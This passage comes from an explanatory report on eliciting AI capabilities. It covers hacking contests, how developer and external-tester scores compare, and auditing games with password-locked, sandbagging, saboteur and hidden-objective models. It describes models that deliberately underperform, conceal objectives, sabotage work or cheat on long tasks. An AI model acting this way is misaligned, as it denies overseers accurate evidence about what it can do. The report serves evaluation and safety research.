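| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $300 | $400 | under $100 |

Every team used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, yet the winner scored about 40 times as much as the last team. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to crashes and similar faults. One large project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably stopped the second- and third-placed systems partway through. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its points for repairs because of a bug in its submission code. Shellphish reported setting its model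 budget incorrectly and spent about $3,000 of the $50,000 available.

Most of these would count as spurious failures under METR's guidelines. They happened even though the final included three unscored practice rounds, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper. Large prizes and two years of work did not guarantee good elicitation, partly because the teams' systems were so complicated.

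Zhang and colleagues tested what simple methods could have done by giving the planted flaws to two ordinary coding agents. A minimal agent, running a Claude model that predated the final, repaired 31 of the 63 flaws, and Claude Code repaired 33 for about $120 in model fees. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system which applied basic techniques reliably would have placed in the top three. The comparison favours the agents, which received inputs known to trigger each flaw and didn't have to manage dozens of projects at once. The finalists also repaired 16 flaws that the simple agents could not.

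Scoring rules also affected the ranking. Wrong submissions reduced a team's score, which dropped Theori from second to third. *AIxCC finals* (2025), by second-placed Trail of Bits, suggests that risk tolerance and an understanding of the scoring probably mattered most. Zhang and colleagues, who include members of the winning team, put reliability first. On either account, the final scores are a poor measure of how much each team got from its models. Penalising false alarms makes sense for software that maintainers will use, but less sense for a tester who wants to know every flaw an AI system could find, because an attacker can discard the failures.

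Together the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), MeriTalk reports. Team Atlanta had 43 correct proofs that a flaw existed, so other teams must have found at least 11 planted flaws that it missed. A sponsor that looked only at the winner would have underestimated what existing methods could find.

### What more computing buys

First Proof, a nonprofit that tests AI on unpublished research mathematics, has published rare data on the cost of better elicitation. In October 2026 it gave five systems one try at each of ten problems, with no human input. About 30 mathematicians graded the solutions without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven problems for $36, while ProofCouncil, an academic team's scaffold, solved nine for $1,888 (First Proof, 2026).

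ProofCouncil therefore cost about 52 times as much and solved two more problems. It also solved two more in the previous round, seven for $3,200 against five for $117. Ten problems are too few to measure the gain precisely, but seeing it in both rounds makes pure luck less likely. Organisation does not explain all of the gain. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Claude and Gemini models in ProofCouncil alongside GPT-6 Astra and a Pro version of it, so other models may have supplied some of the missing steps. At least one of the five systems solved each problem, so another entrant succeeded where ProofCouncil failed.

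### Palisade's elicitation bounty

Palisade's bounty was much smaller. Petrov and Volkov offered AI teams $7,500 in total at two hacking events in March 2025, AI vs. Humans and Cyber Apocalypse. They propose that governments and research agencies fund AI tracks at some of the hundreds of hacking contests held every year, and think established tracks might need little or no further funding. AI developers could use the results to check their own evaluations.

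Palisade published its recruitment record for AI vs. Humans, which is more useful than the scores for judging whether this would work.

| Group | Invited | Accepted | Came unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups selling AI for hacking tests | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Researchers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Frontier AI developers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Individuals | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Palisade had expected the start-ups to want the publicity, but most didn't reply. Petrov and Volkov suggest that these companies serve particular customers and don't need to prove themselves in public, or already do so by ranking high in bug bounty programmes. Twice as many teams joined uninvited as accepted an invitation, so announcing the contest widely worked better than inviting selected teams. Yet Cyber Apocalypse, a week later, attracted only one team besides Palisade, even though Palisade had invited all the earlier entrants.

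The value of the bounty also depends on what Palisade could have achieved alone. At AI vs. Humans, the best outsiders only matched Palisade's own agent, but at Cyber Apocalypse an outside team far outscored it. A sponsor can't know beforehand whether its own agent will fall short, which is a good argument for spending a few thousand dollars on a bounty.

### Who pays, and who stays away

That low price excludes most of the work. Even if CAI's developers had won the entire $7,500, they would have earned only $15 an hour for their 500 hours of work. A bounty can be cheap when people already have something suitable to enter, but a cheap bounty will not pay for months of new work on an unfamiliar task. At the AI Cyber Challenge, running all seven systems in the final cost $359,000, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The prizes for the semifinal and final totaled $22.5 million,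 about 63 times as much.

Larger prizes don't give every entrant a strong incentive. Even if AIMO had paid out its whole $2 million fund, the 4,000 teams would have averaged about $500 each. For most of them, it made sense to copy a good public notebook, make small changes and hope for a lucky run. A sponsor that wants independent attempts could instead pay five or ten teams for their time, keep each team's work secret from the others until the deadline, and add a prize for the best result.

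Self-selection probably makes the winning score an underestimate of what the model can do. The nine start-ups that stayed away sell AI hacking systems, and some of those systems may have been better than the entrants'. A rule that winners must publish their code could put off the same companies, because a method that brings in customers is worth more than a small prize. Dropping the rule might attract them, but then nobody could check how they got their score or whether a person had helped, unless the companies let a trusted organiser inspect the code privately.

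The budgets are also low. A criminal group or a government could spend far more than $7,500 on one valuable target, and would have no five-hour limit. First Proof's results suggest that spending 50 times as much can still bring gains, even with a very strong model. A high score from a cheap bounty is good evidence of what an AI system can do, but a low score mostly shows what people were willing to try for the money.

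Zhang and colleagues recommend that organisers enter simple systems of their own alongside the competitors and keep detailed records of why each entry fails. A plain coding agent costs little to run, and if it beats most of the field, the sponsor learns that the contest has not yet elicited everything the models can do. The later tests suggest that such an agent might have beaten most of the field at the AI Cyber Challenge.

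## Developers' results compared with those of external testers

Entrants in open contests use models that anyone can download or pay for, so their findings come after a model's release. External testers can often start earlier, sometimes with a version the public never gets. Readers can then compare the external tester's score with the developer's, provided they know how the two tests differed.

### How an outside test works

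The developer chooses which version of a model external testers receive. Because it may keep training the model during the tests, they may get an early checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training. UK AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show how much this can matter. The institute runs cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into and take over. The Last Ones is a range that imitates a 32-step attack on a company, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI later reported that a newer checkpoint did so in 6 of 10, and that it also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, which no model had done before. With ten attempts each, luck alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the one on The Last Ones more than a third of the time, but the Cooling Tower result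 makes a real improvement more likely. If Anthropic had published only the newer checkpoint's result on The Last Ones and UK AISI only the earlier one, a reader could easily have attributed the gap to weaker elicitation by the institute.

The tester also needs a version that will attempt the task. In OpenAI's tests of requests designed to get round its cyber safeguards, its Astra model refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider who had only the public versions might conclude that Astra, the stronger model, was worse at hacking. External testers therefore ask for a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained without refusals, or for a version with the safeguards switched off.

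Access to the model's reasoning helps the tester identify why an agent failed. It may have misread the instructions or given up early, for example, which a better prompt might fix. Fine-tuning can remove some bad habits, but only if the developer permits it. METR (2026) reports that for its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without safeguards), the raw reasoning, and a guide for outside assessors on setting up its Codex scaffold. Such a guide makes a poor set-up less likely, but it also makes the outsider's test more like the developer's, so the two teams may miss the same things.

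Testing time is usually short. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three levels of testing. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Standard tests add manual elicitation and take one to two weeks. The most intensive tests, which use expert attackers and sometimes studies of human users, can take several weeks. The institute moves up a level when the lighter tests produce concerning or surprising results. This saves effort, but the light tests involve the least elicitation, so a model could score low because of weak elicitation, and testers would then have no reason to try harder. UK AISI treats how often light tests miss an ability in this way as an open scientific question.

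### What each side can do better

A developer has months with the model, knows how it was trained and can fine-tune it freely. It also has a commercial interest in the results, because a high score on a programming benchmark attracts customers and a low score on a test of dangerous abilities may spare it expensive safeguards or a delay. An external tester has less reason to favour high or low scores and may bring methods that the developer's staff never tried. A tester that works with several companies' models can also notice when a score looks unusual, and a government institute can draw on secret information about real attackers.

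METR tries to close the gap in knowledge by asking developers for written assurances. For METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI stated that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and knew of nothing that would directly contradict the core results. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. Even an honest assurance about techniques and tools covers only those that OpenAI's staff knew about and considered drastic improvements. It might not cover a technique that improved performance by ten percentage points, and it would not cover one that nobody at the company had thought of.

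### Reading a difference between two scores

If an outsider scores higher than the developer on the same model version and tasks, with the same grading, and neither luck nor cheating explains the gap, the developer under-elicited the model by at least the difference. A higher score from the developer has more possible causes. The outsider may have lacked time, compute or a version without refusals, or the developer may have tuned its prompts on the tasks it reported. The significance of matching scores depends on whether the teams used the same scaffold. Two teams that follow the same set-up guide will often get the same score, which confirms that the result is reproducible but gives little evidence of what a different method could reach.

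Developers and external testers rarely use identical settings. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, found that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, matched those from independent runs. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness of the output for one open model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant with so few questions. Outsiders can get little wrong when running such a test, so this agreement is weak evidence that they can match developers on harder work.

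Agent tests leave more room for error. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold altered scores on the repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks because of technical trouble with the rest. If a model passed 70% of those 477, counting the missing tasks as failures would lower its score to 66.8%. Scores also depend on the software connection to the model. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a difference of 23 percentage points on a customer-service test between its own interface and the common format that most companies support. A tester who used the common format for every model, to treat them equally, would have badly under-elicited MiniMax's model.

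### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In 2024, the US and UK institutes ran the first joint tests by two governments, examining an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. Each institute mostly brought its own tasks. The US institute used 40 public hacking challenges from a benchmark called Cybench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.5% and o1 solved 45%. In o1's test, the best comparison model solved 35%. The UK institute used 47 challenges, many of them private. On the apprentice-level cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 46%.

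Two competent government teams tested o1 before its release and disagreed about whether it was better at hacking than existing models. Their tasks and scaffolds differed, so the figures can't show whether the UK institute under-elicited o1 or chose problems that suited it less. If each institute had also run the other's tasks in its own scaffold, the answer might have been clear within days. The reports described their findings as preliminary and the product of limited time and resources.

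METR was more open about its time limit. In September 2024 it had about ten days with early versions of o1, and it concluded that it could not confidently put an upper bound on their abilities. The models reasoned and planned well. A little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR's own guidelines ask testers to fix such failures, but its access ended before it could fix them all. A low score from those ten days would have given very little reassurance, and METR was right not to present it as a limit.

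### o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI. No earlier model had scored above about 2%. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and it scored about 10%.

At least three differences between the tests could each account for part of the 15-point gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's results, so the gap does not by itself show that OpenAI exaggerated or that Epoch AI under-elicited the model. OpenAI used a great deal of computing, and perhaps a stronger scaffold. Epoch AI used a newer edition of the test, with 290 problems instead of 180. OpenAI also tested a December model, while Epoch AI tested the released o3, which OpenAI had prepared for everyday products and which used less computing for each answer. Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the December model to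 find out how much each difference mattered.

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, which Epoch AI disclosed only around the time of the o3 announcement. This access is one more possible explanation for a higher score from OpenAI, and a set of problems held back from the company could have tested it. The access does not establish that OpenAI trained on the problems, and both organizations said they had agreed that OpenAI would not.

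Epoch AI's 10% was the better guide to the product customers could buy. The 25% was more relevant to concerns about what OpenAI could already do in private, even though no outsider had reproduced it.

### METR's reports on OpenAI models

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is one of the more careful attempts by an external tester to check its own score. METR tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which did worse than METR's own, and also changed other choices in its evaluation one at a time.

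| Choice | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2 h 42 min |
| Leave out seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Count cheating runs as successes | 3 h 50 min |

All these figures lie well within the main estimate's confidence interval, which runs from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The agent could use up to 32 million tokens on each attempt, the largest budget METR had used, but its performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million. So a developer with ten times METR's budget would probably not have got a very different result in the same scaffold. Whether it could have got one with another method depends on the assurances.

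Seven months later, the treatment of cheating mattered much more. METR classed some of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent successes as cheating. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours when those runs counted as failures, but counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. A developer and an external tester could get identical behaviour from the model and still publish results that far apart, so anyone who compares two time horizons for a recent model should check how each one treated cheating before asking who elicited more.

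### The cyber ranges in 2026

UK AISI built The Last Ones as a small, weakly defended network, and by the spring of 2026 it was no longer out of reach. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, the second model to do so, though The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that the network had no active defences. The institute then made harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

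| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, with its cyber safeguards off. Four days would have been far too short to find the limits of o1 in 2024. It was enough here because the model succeeded, and a success is informative without further elicitation. Short access is a much bigger problem when a model fails, since more elicitation might have changed the result.

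OpenAI had already reached a similar view on its own. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* says that, after internal tests of Astra and expert assessments, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety policy. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch, and UK AISI said its results supported the rating for both Astra models. Because OpenAI and UK AISI used different tests, their agreement is more convincing than a rerun of OpenAI's tests would have been. But a score of 12 out of 12 leaves no room for improvement, so if another team could get twice as much out of GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy would show only a faster or cheaper break-in.

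Irregular, a private testing company, got a more mixed result from GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. OpenAI's 2025 policy had reserved the "critical" level largely for models that could attack hardened targets without human help, so on this evidence a reader might have rated GPT-6 Astra lower than OpenAI and UK AISI did. Irregular's targets may have been tougher than Zero Energy. The length of the runs may also explain the difference. GPT-6 Astra's median solve in the UK AISI test took 42.6 hours, so a tester who stopped every run after one day would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. Running Irregular's hardened targets with UK AISI's time limit would help show which explanation is right.

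### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

External testers have also begun to check claims that no single benchmark can settle. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up that AI gave its own researchers at less than twofold, but Anthropic was less certain in a private version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true factor above two plausible. METR had access to the private report and calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Both "less than two" and "roughly two" are accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

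METR then made its own estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. This quantity differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's report, because METR guessed that AI caused only about 80% of the current acceleration.

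When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR gives two explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Poor elicitation can make scores too low, so if testers got too little out of the 2024 models and have since improved, part of the apparent acceleration is an improvement in testing. An outsider could check this by rerunning the old models in modern scaffolds.

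METR has also disagreed with Anthropic's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In an earlier review, of the February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because its own tests of the model supported that conclusion, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It criticised a survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and vague questions, and noted that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

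### What the European code requires

Most of these tests happened because a company agreed to them. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to some external testing. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models.

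Signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation to reduce the risk of under-eliciting the model. The code lists fine-tuning and adjustments to computing time, scaffolds, tools and prompts, and the effort should match what realistic misusers could manage. Evaluation teams should have enough time and suitable access, including, where appropriate, access to the model's reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. The main exceptions are when the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, and when the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

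"State of the art" depends on what the best teams can do, which can only be learned by comparing teams, so it can't be reduced to a score or a number of hours. A developer has probably fallen short of the standard if an outsider doubles its score with a scaffold that was public when the developer ran its tests, but probably not if the outsider invented the method a month later. The code gives regulators a reason to want dated records of who tried which methods on which model.

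### Contracts and independence

Developers have usually had some control over what testers publish. The terms of METR's recent work varied a good deal.

| Work | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025 | Model, reasoning traces, written assurances | OpenAI had to review and approve the report |
| Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | Most capable internal models, raw reasoning, other private information | No company could block the report, but each could redact its own private information or withdraw |
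| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final and "railfree" versions, raw reasoning, Codex guide | OpenAI had to review and approve the report |
| Anthropic's research speed, August to October 2026 | Internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact private information, and METR could disclose that it had |

A company's right to approve a report can influence it even if the company changes nothing, because testers may avoid writing what they expect the company to reject. After METR published its report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR told readers who had asked that METR had removed details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of this affected the conclusions. Readers can't verify that, but the list is specific enough to make it believable.

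The pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more freedom, though METR openly acknowledged that limits remained. Any company could have left without public notice before approving the release of its private information. METR also acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it objected to relatively few redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, but it stands by its findings. The right to leave quietly is the most serious of these weaknesses because readers see reports on the companies that stayed and can't tell whether another one left, just as they can't see unpublished failures among re-tests.

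METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing what it had to leave out. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Bot Mutiny notes that partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

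During eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could not freely use the company's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff company computers, desks and almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in September that every leading developer accept outside evaluators on such terms, comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

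Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic. He cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Financial auditors with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

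The point about revocable access is hard to answer, and METR itself has noted that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. The point about closeness is weaker for the results so far. METR has publicly faulted Anthropic's evidence and disputed its reading of an important threshold, which a captured tester would be unlikely to do. Closeness also helps with elicitation, because an evaluator who works beside the developer's staff can learn which tools they use to get the most from a model, though the evaluator may then stop looking for other tools. A sensible arrangement would pair an embedded team with another outside team that gets the same model but no advice.

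Giving external testers deeper access also gives attackers another target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A developer can reasonably ask for strong protection before it shares an unreleased model that lacks safeguards, and smaller testers may not be able to afford that protection.

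In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to any reliance on trusted insiders. Cotra argues that the science of these risks is so young that nobody can set standards while the evidence stays private and the public gets only an expert's verdict. Some secrecy is unavoidable, as in tests of biological risk, where the tasks themselves may be dangerous. But a reader checking whether a developer under-elicited its model needs far less than the full evidence. The checkpoint, the scaffold, the budget per attempt, the number of attempts and the rule on cheating would usually be enough to tell whether two scores are comparable, and a company could publish them without helping a rival much.

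## Experiments in which the hidden ability is known in advance

When a developer and an external tester get similar scores from a model, nobody can tell whether they both found its limit or both missed the same ability. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a model to hide an ability or trait, then checking whether other people or methods can bring it out.

For a hidden ability, the usual measure is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

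recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If a model scores 30% while hiding its ability and 80% when unlocked, a team that gets it to score 70% has recovered 80% of the gap. Recovery can exceed 100%, because the unlocked score is only the best that the experimenters know about.

### Locking an ability behind a password

Much of this work uses password-locked models, which Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a capable model to imitate a small model's weak answers on ordinary prompts and to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password. For example, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code as badly as one with 1 billion unless the prompt included the password.

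Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to restore the ability without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, fine-tuning on one correct example often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model learns less from a single letter than from a whole program. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below its unlocked score, however many examples it was trained on.

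If no person or available model can do a task well, testers won't have good examples of how to do it. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and is trained towards the ones that pass a check. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked less well in mathematics. The locked model produced few correct mathematics attempts to learn from, because it was imitating a model that was very poor at the subject.

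### A verdict that a second team overturned

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared elicitation techniques on locked models and on circuit-broken models, which have had extra training that diverts their internal activity away from the hidden ability. The techniques were prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities in these experiments but steering failed. On programming tasks only fine-tuning worked, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it to testers.

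Fine-tuning probably did best because it trains the model to give strong answers without the password, whereas a prompt has to resemble the password closely enough to trigger them. The model can already produce strong answers, so fine-tuning needs few examples.

A year later, Le and colleagues tried a different form of steering on the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. This method recovered 99% of the gap in one version of Mistral-7B, 94% in another and 44% in Gemma-2-9B. The first team's failure with its own form of steering therefore does not generalize to all steering.

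Le and colleagues compare a model's internal activity when it is locked and unlocked, and find the direction in which the two differ. They then replace the model's position along that direction:

h′ = h − (h · v)v + t v

Here h is the internal activity at one layer, v is the direction (a vector of length one), and t is the position along v when the model is unlocked. In one small model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked position was +68. The hidden ability returned fairly abruptly about 61% of the way between them, near +31. Moving the position to zero recovered only 26% of the gap. Steering that adds a fixed amount can also stop short of the threshold and appear to do nothing.

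But Le and colleagues found the unlocked position by running the model with its password, which an outside tester wouldn't have. *Activation Flow* (2026) tries to remove the need for the password by constructing the missing activity from the locked model and a set of correct answers. The practical gain may still be small. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that this kind of intervention requires access to a model's weights, and anyone with that access can already fine-tune the model. The method also failed on circuit-broken models.

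### Four teams and a hidden objective

In all these studies, the people testing the techniques knew that the model had a lock and which tasks it covered. In blind auditing games, one group prepares the models and another investigates them without being told what is hidden.

Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with four teams. It had trained a model to seek high marks from the automated graders used in AI training, and to keep this objective secret. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts through an API. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside testers often get only API access.

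The result fits the idea that access decided the outcome, but it is weak evidence on its own. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The three-in-four success rate also can't be carried over to ordinary capability tests, because the game tested whether teams could find a motive. A team looking for a motive has to guess what it is, whereas a team eliciting an ability usually knows the task and needs a way to raise the score.

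### Replaying the search with AI agents

People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents replayed the four-team game many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. The API team had neither, which supports the view that it failed because of its limited access.

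Four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, have a 43% chance (1 − 0.87⁴) of producing at least one success. Pooling many agents, which succeeded 42% of the time, therefore did about as well as four independent runs would have with a perfect judge of their findings. Anthropic reports that the agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, so several may have pursued the same wrong one. The pooling step may also have discarded some correct answers. The 42% may itself overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic developed them on the game it used to test them.

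Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 56 models that each hid one of 14 traits. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was correct. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most effective added tool, which gave the model many varied openings of raw text to continue, raised this to 58%.

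The results vary widely between traits, which the averages do not show. In the table, *Petri* is an automated tester that holds conversations with the model and summarizes them. The agent could read these summaries.

| Hidden trait | Chat alone | With another tool |
|---|---|---|
| Scepticism about AI regulation (one version of the model) | 1 of 16 runs | 15 of 16, with varied raw text |
| Giving way to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64, with Petri |
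| Strong concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64, with Petri |

If a chat-only run's true chance of finding the scepticism about regulation is one in sixteen, it would take 43 independent chat-only runs to match the success rate of one run with the better tool. Sixteen runs are too few to estimate that number precisely, but hiring a second or third chat-only team would clearly have helped much less than giving the first team better access.

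Mixing methods helps with the other two traits. On average across the two, chat alone and chat with Petri each succeed about 60% of the time. Two chat-only runs would find a trait at least once 73% of the time on average, compared with 85% for one run of each kind. Teams that use the same kind of method tend to miss the same traits, so a sponsor choosing a second team should look for one that works differently, even if it is no better overall.

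Deeper access did not always help. One model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and none of the tools that examined its internal activity helped the agent notice this. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation revealed the trait in 15 of 16 runs, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points on the hardest group of models, which had learned their traits from example conversations and then been trained not to confess them, using the more effective of two methods.

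A person can also find what an agent misses in the same records. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a blind game with five models, three of which had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to conceal it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, but its reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who read the most suspicious conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. The auditor had recorded evidence against the other two saboteurs but lost it when it combined thousands of results. This game tested for a motive too, but publishing full transcripts would give outsiders the same chance to catch a missed ability.

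### Searching for deliberately low scores

The closest blind test of a hidden ability comes from UK AISI. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four people five models. Two were sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below their ability, and three were harmless. In its first 160 person-hours, the team was not allowed to train the models and classified one of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. With 80 more hours and permission to train, the team got two right.

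Training restored the hidden ability far more reliably than the team identified which models were hiding it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both sandbagging models. For one of them, the researchers showed this only after the game, because the team had run out of time to try training on hacking tasks. As in METR's ten days with o1, the deadline was too short to find an ability that more work would have revealed.

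The same training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models, so a rise did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is a serious problem for investigating deception but a much smaller one for measuring capability. If a model scores ten points higher after seeing one example, the higher score is the better estimate of what it can do, whatever the reason for the lower one.

One result also shows that the experimenters didn't know the most a model could score. On the hacking tasks, the password raised one model's score by 13 points, while training on a single demonstration raised it by about 35. The extra 22 points or so came either from ability the model already had but the password didn't unlock, or from something it learned from the demonstration. A team that recovers all of the ability the experimenters hid may still be well short of the model's limit.

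UK AISI used only one team, so its game can't show how often a second team would have succeeded where the first failed. Anthropic's game had several teams but hid a motive rather than an ability. An experiment could estimate that rate by giving the same locked model to ten blind teams with equal access. Letting another ten teams fine-tune the model would show how much fine-tuning helps.

### How much access is enough

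Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access in a more controlled way. They trained small neural networks as auditors, varying each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of a model's internal activity it could see. For detecting lies by language models, seeing the first internal layer gave most of the benefit of access. When the auditor's training hadn't included the kind of lie being tested, seeing more layers did not always help, but using a larger auditor still did. For estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, extra queries and computing mattered more than access.

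These automated auditors are much simpler than a human team, and none of them tried to elicit an ability. Still, the results make it unlikely that every tester needs all the access a developer has. A tester who can't get the weights might negotiate for more queries. For capability tests, the password-lock experiments suggest that permission to fine-tune is the most useful access to request.

### How closely a locked model resembles an under-elicited one

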